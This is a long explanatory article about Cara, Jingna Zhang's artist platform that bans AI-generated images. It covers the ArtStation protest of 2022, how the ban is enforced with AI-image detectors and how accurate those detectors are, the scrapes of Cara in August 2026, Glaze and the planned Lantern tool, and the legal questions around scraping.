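# Cara, Jingna Zhang's platform for artists, and its ban on AI-generated work

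## Why did Jingna Zhang start Cara?

Cara is a website and mobile app where artists show finished work to clients and employers and talk to one another in a social feed. It bans AI-generated images and prohibits training AI models on the work it hosts. The photographer Jingna Zhang founded it and runs it with volunteers. Nanda (2026) reported in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* that Cara had 1.5 million registered users in August 2026, the same month someone copied more than 12 million images from the site.

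Zhang, who is Singaporean, has worked in fashion and fine art photography for nearly twenty years, and her pictures have appeared in Vogue, Elle and Harper's Bazaar. She also grew up in online art communities and was an early member of CGHub, a site for digital artists. According to Aftermath's 2024 article *Fed Up With Meta's AI Bullshit, Artists Are Fleeing*, CGHub later closed and ArtStation took its place. Artists of Zhang's generation had therefore already changed platforms before ArtStation made the decisions that set off the events below.

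Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many existing examples and uses them to produce new images, text or sound. An image generator's examples, called its training data, are mostly pictures paired with captions, and there can be billions of them. Nobody commissions that many pictures, so developers get them largely by scraping, the automated bulk copying of material from websites. An artist's online portfolio is about as easy to copy as anything else on the web. Once the developer has trained the model, a user types a short description, called a prompt, and the model produces a matching picture. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion brought this technology to a wide public in 2022.

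### The protest on ArtStation

ArtStation, owned by the games company Epic, is a portfolio site popular with game and film artists. It claimed more than 3 million users in 2022, when AI-generated images spread among the portfolios that recruiters browse. Members wanted the company to do something about them.

On 13 December 2022 the artist Nicholas Kole posted a protest image by Alexander Nanitchkov, with the words "No to AI generated images", to his ArtStation account and called for an official policy. Others posted the same image or their own versions. According to Know Your Meme's *ArtStation Anti-AI Protest*, the protest images made up most of ArtStation's trending page that day, and a screenshot of the page drew 99,500 likes on Twitter.

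The next day the art director Neil Blevins asked ArtStation for a filter to help clients find art by people, in a request that Game World Observer reprinted. ArtStation published a list of questions and answers the same day, which said that its rules did not prohibit members from using AI to make the work they posted. According to 80 Level's *ArtStation Responds to the No to AI Generated Images Protest*, the company also planned tags that would let artists allow or disallow the use of their art for non-commercial research and for commercial AI. Later that month it introduced a simpler NoAI tag, a label in a web page's code that marks the content as not for AI training. Scrapers can ignore the label, but ArtStation also changed its terms of service to prohibit companies from training art generators on tagged work.

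Much of the anger was caused by a sentence in ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022), which said the company did not want to "become a gatekeeper with site terms that stifle AI research and commercialization". PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* reported that the most popular Twitter reply to the original announcement, with 14,600 likes, expressed a wish to "ratio" ArtStation, meaning to get more likes than the post it answered.

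Retellings tend to omit the second half of that sentence, which limits it to AI work that respects artists' choices and copyright law. ArtStation also had a legal argument. Nobody knew whether copyright law allowed companies to train on public images, and the tag let artists record a refusal whatever the courts decided. ArtStation said that leaving the tag off neither gave nor withheld permission. The company denied having any deals with makers of AI generators and promised not to sell or license members' art. This position is more defensible than its critics allowed. Some members were plainly using AI, and ArtStation preferred to let each artist decide.

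ArtStation's tag was off by default, so it did nothing for artists who hadn't heard of it. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reported this complaint and another, that users had to tag their works one by one. But ArtStation's own notice describes an account setting that tags all current and future projects at once, so the company may have added the setting in response.

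Carter (2022) reported in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform* that by 23 December ArtStation had begun to hide or remove protest posts, saying they broke its terms of service. In February 2023, when Cara was already open, ArtStation added a way to hide AI work in its galleries, search and marketplaces, which was close to what Blevins had asked for.

### From idea to launch

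Zhang had hoped that ArtStation would ban AI-generated images. Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara*, which draws on an interview with her, traces the plan for a new platform to ArtStation's statement about not stifling research. She paid for the project herself and built it with a small team of volunteers.

Zhang had the idea before the quarrel, though. In Zhang (2024), *Photography, Go, & AI*, a talk given to machine-learning researchers at the NeurIPS conference, she mentioned that she had been trying to build a platform for artists around 2016. She went to technology conferences then to learn about recommendation systems, the software that chooses what a user sees, and people she met there convinced her that AI would reach art sooner than most artists expected. ArtStation's statement therefore seems to have prompted her to act on a plan she had held for years, which may help explain why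 Cara opened only 19 days later.

Sources disagree about Cara's launch date because they are dating different events. Zhang says she created Cara in 2022, which fits a start in December of that year. The launch date of 15 December 2022 given in some sources seems to come from the web address's registration record. Cara opened for public testing on 2 January 2023, which is the best date for when artists could first use the platform. Statista's *Cara* gives 23 October 2023, the launch date of the mobile app. In August 2026, Cara still described itself as in beta.

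### Zhang's reasons

Consent comes up in nearly everything Zhang has written on the subject. Cara's About page objects that AI companies use copyrighted work and private personal data "without our consent". For photographers, consent affects income. Zhang told the NeurIPS audience that magazines often pay very little for a shoot, and that photographers sometimes work for free or pay the costs themselves. Freelancers accept those terms because they keep the copyright and can sell or license the pictures later. A company that trains on the pictures without a licence doesn't pay the fees that freelancers rely on. The artist may never find out, since checking whether a picture was in the training data requires access to the dataset.

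Zhang (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI's Impact on Artists*, disputes an argument often made in defence of AI training, that a model learns from pictures much as an art student does, and students don't need a licence to look. She argues that no student can take in billions of images or put tens of thousands of colleagues out of work at once, and that human artists pay into the system they learn from through courses, museum tickets and reference books. These are good reasons to think that AI training and human learning have different economic effects, but they give weaker support to the claim that training needs a licence. That is a separate legal question, which Zhang has taken to court.

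Zhang's first case did not involve AI. In 2022 she learned that the painter Jeff Dieschburg had mirrored one of her photographs for a painting, which won a prize at an art biennale in Luxembourg and went on sale for thousands of euros. She says he claimed the right to use the picture because he had found it online. A Luxembourg court ruled for Dieschburg on 7 December 2022, a week before ArtStation's answer to the protesters, but Zhang appealed and won in May 2024. In 2023 she joined a class action (a suit that a few people bring on behalf of many) in the United States against companies including Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. According to Giraffe Heroes' *Jingna, Zhang*, a second class action, which she brought with several cartoonists, accuses Google of misusing billions of copyrighted images to train its image generator Imagen. One of the two suits had reached an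 important next stage by the summer of 2024, and Nanda still listed Zhang as a party to both on 25 August 2026.

Image generators also let people imitate a particular artist by putting the artist's name in the prompt. The software company Kapwing found 46,791 prompts naming Annie Leibovitz on Midjourney's public chat server, according to PetaPixel's *The Most Prompted Photographers on AI Image Generator Midjourney Revealed* (2025). Less famous artists' names are used too. A list of 4,700 artists, filed as a court exhibit in a suit against Midjourney and other companies, circulated widely at the end of 2023, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Viral Lists Reveal Artists Whose Work May Have Trained an A.I*. The vendor Artvy includes Zhang's own style in its style library, under the title *Zhang Jingna AI Art Style Inspiration*.

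It is less clear how much this practice influenced the decision to start Cara, and the About page does not mention it. But Zhang had long worried about imitation. In 2015 she asked the AI researcher Yann LeCun whether someone could train a model on the style of her work, and came away thinking that it was only a question of when. Ten years later a stranger ran one of her photographs through OpenAI's image model, asking it to open the sitter's eyes and keep everything else as similar as possible. In a response quoted in *Creatives dread AI prompters disrupting the integrity of their work*, Zhang said that she and a team had stuck petals onto the sitter's skin one at a time, and that it felt like an insult to hear that AI could do this.

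Zhang's most direct explanation is practical. She told the NeurIPS audience that she created Cara "so there would exist a platform where people could easily find human artists". This is Blevins's complaint from December 2022, from the point of view of the people hiring. Recruiters and art directors spend more and more time weeding out applicants with AI-generated portfolios, as Zhang wrote in the 2025 paper, and art lovers resent being unable to filter out such images when browsing. This argument doesn't depend on copyright. Even if every AI company had paid for its training data, an art director looking for someone who can draw would still want to know whether the applicant had drawn the portfolio.

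Another reason was the conduct of existing platforms. Cara says on its About page that an art site may be unable to solve the legal and ethical problems of AI datasets by itself. It asks for "solidarity and respect" toward artists and accuses many platforms of turning away from their users' pleas. In her own note on the page, Zhang writes that if the major companies won't take a stand, artists should build a home for themselves. At least some early members joined for this reason. The artist Kim Hu told Aftermath that she was among the first to join, because she was tired of ArtStation letting AI images in "with no guardrails".

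### What Zhang expects from AI

Although Cara bans AI-generated work, it calls generative AI potentially a powerful tool on its About page and predicts that the creative industries will use it heavily. It also asks governments to regulate how companies use data and to provide safety nets for people affected by AI.

Those two requests address different problems. Rules on data would deal with consent and payment, but a model trained entirely on licensed pictures could still put illustrators out of work. According to Giraffe Heroes, Zhang expected 60 to 80 per cent of artists to lose their jobs within two to five years if nothing else changed, even with the ethical issues resolved. This is a personal forecast, and a very high one, but it explains why she wants more than a licensing scheme.

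Zhang also rejects the idea that artists object to AI because they dislike new technology. Artists were experimenting with earlier image-generating models years before the commercial boom, and one of the two brothers who created Photoshop was working at a visual effects studio when they made it. In the 2025 paper, she argues that consent and compensation must come before any discussion of AI's benefits.

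Zhang compares AI's effect on art with its effect on the board game Go, which she has played on and off for years. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Professional Go survived because people still watch humans play humans. In *Photography, Go, & AI*, she argued that art has no separate league for humans, because AI-generated pictures compete with human-made ones for the same jobs, and that the models were trained on the work of the people they replace. Cara looks much like an attempt to set up such a league, although Zhang did not describe it that way.

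All this makes her wary of absolute promises. The About page criticises platforms that pledge "no AI forever" without considering that artists may have to use AI tools at work in the coming years. Cara plans to keep its own ban unless regulation resolves the problems with datasets, and even then it would want clear labels on AI-generated content so that people could still search for human-made art. Some members hope for a longer commitment. Karla Ortiz, an artist and a party to the suit against Stability AI and Midjourney, told Aftermath that she wanted Cara to stay centred on human work even in a distant future where AI was "ethical and non-exploitative".

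## What does Cara's ban on AI-generated images cover, and how is it enforced?

Cara states its ban on its About page. It "won't host AI-generated portfolios unless" the ethical and privacy problems of datasets "are resolved via regulation", because it does not agree with generative AI tools "in their current unethical form". Even if legislators pass laws that clearly protect artists, Cara would still want labels on AI-generated content.

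The ban is therefore conditional, and the condition is harder to meet than it may look. Training an image generator entirely on licensed pictures would not meet it, because a private licence is not regulation. A court win for artists, even in Zhang's own suits, would not meet it either if the statement is read literally. The statement leaves open who would decide that the problems were over, and whether a law in one country would be enough. It also doesn't commit Cara to admitting AI work at that point, although the line about labels suggests that Cara would.

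The artist David Revoy (2024), who opposes generative art, lists this "conditional no to AI" among the site's negative points in *A critique of Cara.app* because it is not a "no forever". He objects more broadly that Cara is proprietary, closed and centralised, and he expects the owners of any such platform to eventually change its terms in ways that members dislike. To someone who expects this, a conditional ban looks like one the owners already plan to drop.

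Revoy reads the wording correctly. Cara chose it because artists may come to need AI at work. A permanent promise wouldn't protect members much more, since whoever controls the site could rewrite it as easily as a conditional one. Regulating datasets wouldn't help art directors find human artists, which is a more awkward problem. Cara uses labels for that, but they work only if uploaders are honest or something catches those who aren't. Cara would therefore still need a way to detect AI images after lifting the ban.

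### Portfolios, posts and borderline cases

Members choose whether to mark an uploaded picture as a post or as part of a portfolio, according to PetaPixel's *Cara App, an Anti-AI and Instagram Alternative, Explodes in Popularity* (2024). Cara's statement mentions only portfolios, and its App Store listing describes a detector that removes AI images "from user portfolios". Other descriptions are broader. Revoy understood the rule to forbid posting AI art on Cara at all, and Zhang wrote in 2023 of filtering out AI uploads, without limiting this to portfolios. Most likely, Cara doesn't want AI-generated art anywhere on the site and concentrates its automatic check on portfolios, but these descriptions don't confirm this.

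Cara would have a good reason to treat portfolios and the feed differently. Recruiters look at portfolios, while artists use the feed to talk, including about AI. An artist who wants to complain about an AI imitation of her work may need to show it, which a ban on every AI image would prohibit but a filter on portfolios would allow. It is unclear whether Cara makes an explicit exception for such posts.

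Cara's statement doesn't define "AI-generated", so it's unclear whether the ban covers partly AI-made work, such as that of an illustrator who paints over a generated background or a photographer who removes a lamp post with an AI editing tool. The penalty for members who repeatedly break the rule is also unclear. Cara also bans "not safe for work" content, and Revoy's readers pointed out in 2024 that the platform hadn't defined that term either, which is a problem for artists who post nude studies.

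In practice, software may decide many of the mixed cases. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reported that most of the detectors it tested missed AI alterations to real images. Most also classified an altered picture of an arrested woman, which the White House had posted, as real. These images were not artworks, but if detectors do as badly on paintings, light use of AI will pass Cara's check whatever the rule is, and the artists most likely to get into trouble will be those who admit to it.

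### What happens to an upload

Cara checks images with a detector from an outside company, Hive, that estimates whether generative AI made them. Zhang at first kept the company's name private. On 4 April 2023 she explained on Twitter that this was standard practice to prevent abuse, but named Hive anyway because it was already popular with artists.

Her caution made sense, because someone who knows which detector a site uses can run a picture through it at home and keep altering the picture until it passes. But openness also helps artists who are afraid of a false alarm, because they can check their work with the same detector before uploading it.

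Detectors of this kind typically turn a picture into a long list of numbers and combine these into a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold and flags every picture that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more AI images but also produces more false positives, which are human-made images wrongly flagged as AI-generated. Cara does not appear to have published its threshold or its error rates.

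The App Store listing describes the filtering as automatic, and the software review site G2 says the detector "rejects" AI-generated images from portfolios. Release notes for an early version of the app mention a fix to an "AI flagged alert" related to editing portfolio posts, so the app evidently showed members some kind of warning at that stage. It is unclear whether a flagged picture disappeared, stayed hidden until someone looked at it, or could still go into the feed.

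Human reviewers can check only a small part of what members upload. PetaPixel reported in June 2024 that Cara's team was too small to review every image by hand, and that Zhang expected limited resources to remain a problem. She also wrote that spammers and bots had started to appear on the platform. Cara still relies on volunteers, who can realistically review only images that are flagged or that members report. It is unclear how Cara handles reports, or whether an artist can appeal a flag to a person. The lack of a clear appeal process is the most serious gap in Cara's explanation, because even good detectors wrongly flag some artists' work.

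### How accurate are AI image detectors?

A detector learns from examples, so its accuracy depends heavily on whether it has seen pictures from the generator in question. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) tested this on art in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*. They trained five detectors on 105,000 pictures in ten styles, from Renaissance painting to ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints). A third of the pictures were human works, and the rest came from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

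For the main test, Thakur and colleagues took 10,000 other human artworks and used software to write a description of each. They gave the descriptions to a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which produced 10,000 AI pictures with similar subjects and styles. Without this matching, a detector might do well or badly because of what the pictures showed. They left the detectors and their thresholds unchanged.

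| Detector | AI images missed, older generators | AI images missed, newer generator | Human works wrongly flagged in the newer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.3% | 43.2% | 0.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 2.8% | 44.4% | 2.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.2% | 52.6% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 3.8% | 53.8% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.1% | 58.1% | 8.2% |

The detectors became far worse at catching AI images but hardly worse at recognising human ones. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the AI images in the realist style and a quarter of those in the ukiyo-e style. Nobody had altered the images to fool the detectors, so an uploader on a site with such a detector would only need to switch to a newer generator to get past it.

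These results probably make a commercial service look worse than it is. Thakur and colleagues did not test Hive, which can retrain its detector as new generators appear, and they deliberately did not retrain the detectors they tested. Their best detector still scored a random AI picture higher than a random human one about 97 per cent of the time, so it could tell the two groups apart fairly well. Its threshold was too high for the new generator's pictures. An operator could lower the threshold after collecting some examples, though by then many pictures might already be in people's portfolios. The human works were also mostly in historical styles, and a detector may behave differently on the digital illustration common on Cara.

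Detectors also tend to be less accurate on more recent generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares 12 versions of research detectors on images from 33 generators. None of the detectors had been trained on images from those generators. The best accuracy was 99.8 per cent on the old Stable Diffusion 1.3. It fell from 98.5 per cent on Midjourney 5 to 89.5 per cent on Midjourney 7, and no detector exceeded 76.4 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

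Even these figures overstate how well a platform would do, because they use the best detector for each generator, and a platform has to choose its detector in advance. The detector that scored 99.8 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.3 scored only 79.2 per cent on Midjourney 7. Images from recent generators aren't always hard to detect, though, and the best detector scored 95.2 per cent on Google's Nano Banana Pro. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also reports that four recent detectors did well on two older collections of test images and worse on pictures from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2.

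NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Hive and four other tools, giving each 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran. Overall, the tools wrongly labelled the photographs as AI-generated 13.33 per cent of the time. The worst tool did so 40 per cent of the time, and PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* identifies it as ScamAI.

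Hive was wrong about at most four of the 15 photographs, and possibly none. The five tools made 75 judgements in total, of which ten were wrong, and ScamAI made six of those errors. This is weak evidence either way, because a tool that got all 15 right could still have a true error rate of almost 20 per cent, and news photographs may not be a good guide to paintings.

### What a flag means for an artist

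Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many artists' work. Suppose members upload 10,000 pictures, 200 of them AI-generated, and the detector catches 98 per cent of the AI pictures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human-made ones. It would flag 196 AI pictures and miss four, but it would also flag 98 human-made pictures, so a third of its flags would be wrong.

The cause is that human pictures outnumber AI pictures 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the human ones adds up. If *p* is the share of uploads that are AI-generated, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human work that it wrongly flags, then:

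$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + rp}$$

If Cara's ban works and people stop trying to upload AI images, *p* falls and each flag becomes less reliable. With 50 AI pictures among the 10,000 instead of 200, two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, even though the detector would be as good as before.

The choice of detector matters just as much. At the error rates Thakur and colleagues measured on the newer generator, their best detector would catch about 114 of the 200 AI pictures and wrongly flag about 19 human ones. ResNet-18 would catch only 84 and wrongly flag about 800 human pictures, so nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

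A 1 per cent error rate applies to every picture an artist uploads. If the errors were random, someone with 30 pictures would have about a one in four chance of at least one false flag. But the errors probably aren't random. An artist whose style resembles what the detector has learned to associate with AI could be flagged repeatedly, while most members never are. A rule that penalised members for repeated flags would affect that artist most.

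False accusations of using AI already affect how some artists work. TechNews' *The uncomfortable tension caused by AI in artistic non-realism* describes how its writer removed pieces from a portfolio after people mistook designs made with parametric modelling, in which adjustable rules generate the shapes, for AI. It also describes artists who turn to realism to avoid suspicion. These cases didn't come from Cara. Realism also offers little protection, since Thakur and colleagues' detectors missed more AI pictures in that style than in any other.

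Human review can correct many of these mistakes with a manageable amount of work. In the invented example, a reviewer would look at 294 pictures instead of 10,000. But a reviewer who judges by eye could confirm a false flag on an artist with an unusual style. Thakur and colleagues cite earlier research in which expert artists were better than non-experts at spotting AI images, but tended to mistake unusual or abstract human work for AI. Sketches and layered working files are better evidence. PhotoWorkout advises photographers to keep their layered files and to ask whether anyone has tried a second detector.

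Cara's size makes even this difficult. If each of its 1.5 million registered users uploaded one picture, the same rates would produce about 44,000 flags, nearly 15,000 of them on human work. The volunteers could reduce that number by setting a high threshold, but more AI images would get through. That is probably the better mistake, because other members can see and report an AI picture in a portfolio, whereas the artist may be the only person who knows when the filter wrongly rejects a picture.

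## Can Cara keep its users' work out of AI training?

Cara promises not to sell its members' work or train AI on it, and it gives no one else permission to train on it. But neither policy can stop people from copying pictures that anyone can view, and in August 2026 three people did so within ten days.

Only Cara can break the promise, and there is no sign that it has. But members mostly have to take this on trust, because outsiders can't inspect the site's code and, as Revoy points out, its owners could sell to a third party at any time.

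Cara backs up its refusal to outsiders with six measures, three of which depend on the scraper's cooperation.

| Measure | What it does | Does it depend on the scraper's goodwill? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Prohibit unauthorised scraping | Yes, unless a court enforces them |
| NoAI tags | Label pages as not for AI training | Yes |
| robots.txt | Lists what automated visitors may collect | Yes |
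| Staying out of federated networks | Keeps posts from spreading automatically to other sites | No, but it doesn't protect Cara's own pages |
| Anti-bot defences | Slow down or block visitors that seem to be automated | No, but a skilled or patient scraper may get past them |
| Glaze | Misleads AI models about an artist's style | No, but it doesn't prevent copying |

### Tags, robots.txt and federation

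Cara puts a NoAI tag on every upload by default, whereas ArtStation's members had to find a setting first in 2022. In PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It*, Zhang says Cara also uses its robots.txt file to tell bots not to scrape for AI.

A scraper can ignore both. But in research that Patringenaru describes for the University of California, big companies' crawlers, the programs they use to collect web pages, generally respected robots.txt. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was the only one that the researchers could clearly show did not. Big companies are also the most able to train an image generator from scratch, so a request that most of them respect is worth making.

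Many artists can't make that request on their own websites. The same researchers found that more than three quarters of 1,100 artists' sites were on third-party services, most of which don't let customers change robots.txt. Squarespace was the only service with a simple switch for blocking AI crawlers, and only 17 per cent of the artists using it had turned the switch on. Yet 75 per cent of the artists surveyed wanted to block such crawlers, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Cara's default settings make the request for its members, which most artists seem to want and few manage on their own.

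The same article notes that these signals don't follow a picture once it leaves the artist's own site. The same is true when a picture leaves Cara. If someone copies pictures from Cara and publishes them as a dataset, an AI company can get them by downloading the dataset, even if its own crawler obeys robots.txt.

Joining a federated network such as Mastodon, in which independently run sites exchange posts, would create more copies of this kind. The blog post *Protecting artists on the fediverse* begins with the case for joining, which is that artists could publish on a site that suits their needs and still reach people on Threads, Flipboard and Mastodon. Zhang kept Cara out to make it clear that Cara did not want its users' data scraped, although she says this made it unpopular with artists. As a result, artists lose some of their potential audience, but Cara's rules apply wherever Cara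 itself shows their work.

The anti-bot defences are the only measure on the list meant to keep out scrapers that don't cooperate. Such defences typically limit how many pages a visitor can load and block visitors that behave like programs. A portfolio site can't set the page limit very low, because an art director may want to look through hundreds of pictures in an afternoon.

### Glaze

Glaze changes the picture itself. When developers train an image generator, software converts each picture into numbers that represent its features, including its style. Glaze creates a version of the picture in a very different style, then searches for small pixel changes that bring the original's numbers close to that version's. To a person, the changed picture looks nearly the same as the original. A model trained on enough of these pictures learns to connect the artist's name with the wrong style, so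 its imitations of the artist are poor.

In December 2023, Cara added Glaze, a tool meant to protect artists from style mimicry. PetaPixel's *Cara’s Glaze Integration Provides Artists Protection Against AI Scraping* (2023) describes this aim correctly, but its headline is misleading because Glaze doesn't prevent scraping. A scraper can download a treated picture as easily as any other, and a model can still learn what a horse looks like from a treated picture of one.

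In 2024, a sudden rise in traffic caused problems across the site, and Cara temporarily shut down its Glaze service. Arts Help's *Cara’s Booming* reported that the service would return once Cara had solved its app security and access problems. It is unclear whether the service has returned, or how many of the pictures people copied in August 2026 had any such protection. Artists can also run Glaze themselves before uploading.

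The Glaze Project warns that its tool, Glaze, is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry", because a future algorithm could defeat it and leave older pictures exposed. According to the University of Cambridge (2025), researchers later found weaknesses that mean Glaze and a related tool, NightShade, can't reliably stop models from training on artists' work. An artist can treat a picture again with a better version of Glaze, but this won't change the copies that scrapers already have.

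### The August 2026 scrapes

A dataset of about 12 million images from Cara appeared on 13 August. The date comes from Cara's timeline, as summarised in 林's *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找* (2026), a Taiwanese article about how artists can trace their work in AI datasets. The man responsible, nicknamed Heft, announced on DefendingAIArt, a Reddit forum for supporters of AI art, that he had "scraped all of Cara". He called it a "fun project", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026).

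Heft said that the images totaled just over 12 terabytes and that copying them had cost him under $10, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per image. Nanda reported that the scrape cost Zhang "a few thousand dollars" in server fees.

PetaPixel pointed out that 12 million images are too few to build a new image generator, which takes billions. But people can adapt an existing generator to a particular style with far fewer images, and Glaze was meant to prevent this kind of imitation.

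Zhang made the scrape public on 14 August. Heft had regarded the pictures as open source and thought using them to develop new AI models served the greater good. Zhang replied that even people who work with open-source material respect its licences, and that Cara's users had never agreed to this use. Heft later apologised and deleted the dataset. Zhang told Nanda that Heft "didn't realise how hurt people would get". It is unclear whether anyone else had copied the dataset by then, and deleting it would not have removed their copies.

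On 15 August a second person scraped Cara, collecting about 9 million links to images. Nanda describes this person as a copycat who was inspired by Heft, had never scraped a website before and used generative AI tools to do it. The dataset went up on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Cara contacted both the scraper and Hugging Face without success, and the dataset was still online on 25 August.

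According to 林, Hugging Face told Forbes that the dataset contained only links to artworks that were public elsewhere, not copies. Nanda writes that the second scraper released images, but Cara also says in its timeline that these were links.

Links give Cara and its members slightly more control than copies would. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from Cara, which can try to block the downloads, and a picture that the artist has deleted may no longer be there. Cara also pays for the traffic, though. Hugging Face's answer may be correct, but it doesn't help the artists much, because developers can still use the links to download pictures for training. LAION-5B, the dataset used for early versions of Stable Diffusion, was itself a list of links and captions.

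On 22 August Zhang revealed a third scrape. It took only about 123,000 images, but it also took names, locations, comments and written posts. Someone could use that data to find or harass a particular artist without training a model. In *The Great Scrape*, the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog warn that scraping for AI can expose people to surveillance, harassment and automated decisions.

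Heft carried out only the first of the three scrapes, and accounts that attribute all three to him are wrong. Cara's timeline lists the second scraper as a different person, and Nanda counts three scrapers. Heft also made a tool that let members check whether the second scraper had taken their pictures.

### Lantern

Heft and Zhang then began work on a larger tool, Lantern, which would tell artists when their pictures appear in a public dataset. 林 gives details from a WIRED report of 28 August, for which the magazine interviewed both. An artist would first create a one-way fingerprint of each picture, a code that can't be turned back into the picture. Lantern would store only the fingerprints, so it would not become another collection of pictures to copy. It would regularly check newly published image datasets for matches and send the artist a link to any dataset that contained one.

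Cara plans to make Lantern open source. It has not published a list of the datasets Lantern will check, or figures on how many copies Lantern is likely to find. Lantern could miss resized or cropped copies, depending on the type of fingerprint it uses. If a dataset contains only links, Lantern would have to fetch the pictures or match their addresses instead.

Lantern also couldn't check what a company collects privately. A match would show that a picture was in a dataset, but not that anyone had trained a model on it. It would still be useful evidence for an artist who wants to complain to the host or go to court. Lantern was still in development on 1 September, and it is unclear whether Cara had released it by December 2026.

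### The legal fund and the law

Zhang opened a legal fund on GoFundMe on 23 August. It raised about $66,000 in a day, according to the Hungarian article *A Cara felvenné a harcot az adatlopással szemben* (PCWPlus), and had reached $70,000 by 25 August. Zhang said the money would go mainly towards legal advice about Cara's options. It is unclear how much Cara has spent, or whether it had sued any of the scrapers by December 2026.

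US law does not clearly prohibit scraping public pages to train AI. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that owners of scraped data have sued under various legal theories. Cara's most obvious claim would be breach of contract, because its terms of service prohibit unauthorised scraping.

That claim could fail because federal copyright law may override it. In X Corp. v. Bright Data, a federal court in California dismissed X's claim that Bright Data had broken X's terms of service by scraping users' posts. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted, or overrode, this state-law claim because the two covered much the same ground. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that Anthropic has used a similar argument against a suit by Reddit.

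Other courts may decide differently, and Cara could argue that it is defending its members' wishes, whereas X wanted to control posts that belonged to other people. If that failed, the artists, who own the copyright in most of the pictures, would have to sue for infringement. They would need to organise, and they might win very little from a hobbyist. Zhang's existing class actions are against companies, which can pay damages.

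Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission issued guidance in July 2026 that is more favourable to scrapers. According to Nanda, it allows organisations developing generative AI to scrape publicly available data without consent. They must carefully assess whether personal data behind "digital barriers", such as a paywall or a registration requirement, still counts as publicly available. The guidance covers personal data, not copyright, so it is most relevant to material like the names and locations in the third scrape.

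Zhang wants stronger laws, but a general ban on scraping would also affect people who have not harmed artists. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Tori Noble argued that journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive all depend on automated access to public pages. She also acknowledged that AI bots can slow websites down or take them offline. Lantern would also need automated access to public datasets, so Zhang presumably needs a law that distinguishes between purposes for scraping.

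### Does Cara give artists false security?

Several people on the Reddit forum blamed Cara for the first scrape. One called its promise of protection "meaningless" and said artists who relied on it were "under false security", because bots can see any image that people can see. Another compared Cara to someone who puts up a sign saying "I hate burglars" and leaves the door unlocked.

Zhang answered that "a door not being bank vault-strong isn't an invitation to violate". She is right that weak security doesn't amount to consent, though Cara can't keep a determined scraper out, as her critics say. Whether Cara gave artists a false sense of security depends on what they believed when they uploaded their work.

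Cara says in its FAQ that nothing can guarantee that public work will escape scraping. It had given a similar warning earlier, according to Ion Interactive's *From Meta to Cara* (apparently from 2024), when it compared NoAI tags to a door lock that some experienced intruders might break. This comparison is too generous, because tags don't slow scrapers down the way a lock slows an intruder. The critic's comparison to a sign describes the tags better, though it leaves out the anti-bot defences. Some press coverage also oversold Cara. PetaPixel said it was designed to let photographers share work without fear of scraping, and an artist who had read only that could reasonably feel misled.

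Revoy had raised another objection in 2024, that a collection of purely human work would be very attractive to AI companies. Cara's ban on AI images leaves scrapers with less AI work to filter out, but there is little evidence that this attracted Heft. PetaPixel thought he chose Cara simply because it opposed AI, and the wording of his announcement supports this. Cara's public stance therefore probably makes it a target, although work posted on any other public site can be scraped too.

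Supporters of AI art disagreed about the scrape. Some praised Heft as a hero, while others thought he had shown no respect for a community that had clearly said no. One wrote, "We can be pro-AI and still ethical," and another resented the assumption that all AI art supporters approved. AsiaOne reported that the announcement had since disappeared and that Heft had been banned.

Cara could make scraping harder by showing pictures only to people with an account. This might also help under guidance like Singapore's, which treats registration as a barrier. Zhang has ruled it out, telling supporters that artists should be able to share their work with the world without others violating their rights, and that she would not close the site to the public because some people think consent "isn't always valid". Many artists also post publicly to get commissions, and a client who is only browsing may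 not bother to register. A scraper could also get around the requirement by opening an account.

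## How does Cara compete with Instagram and ArtStation, and who pays for it?

Cara combines a social feed like Instagram's with portfolios like ArtStation's, and unlike either, it bans AI-generated images. Instagram and ArtStation have far larger audiences and steadier income. Since September 2026, ArtStation has also refused, on its members' behalf, to allow AI training on their work, as Cara already did. The ban on AI-generated images is therefore now the clearest difference between Cara and ArtStation.

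| | Cara | Instagram | ArtStation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | Bans them | Has no general ban | Allows them, but marketplace products need a label |
| AI training on members' work | Refuses by default | Meta announced in 2024 that it would train on public posts | Refuses by default since September 2026 |
| Feed | Chronological, with custom tabs | An algorithm chooses much of it | Has a recommendation algorithm |
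| Portfolio | Separate from social posts | No separate portfolio | The site's main purpose |
| Job listings | Yes | No dedicated board | Yes |
| Audience | 1.5 million registered users | Billions of users | Over 10.5 million registered users |
| Income | Zhang's money, donations, in-app purchases | Mostly advertising | Includes Pro subscriptions and marketplaces |

### Feeds, jobs and the people who hire

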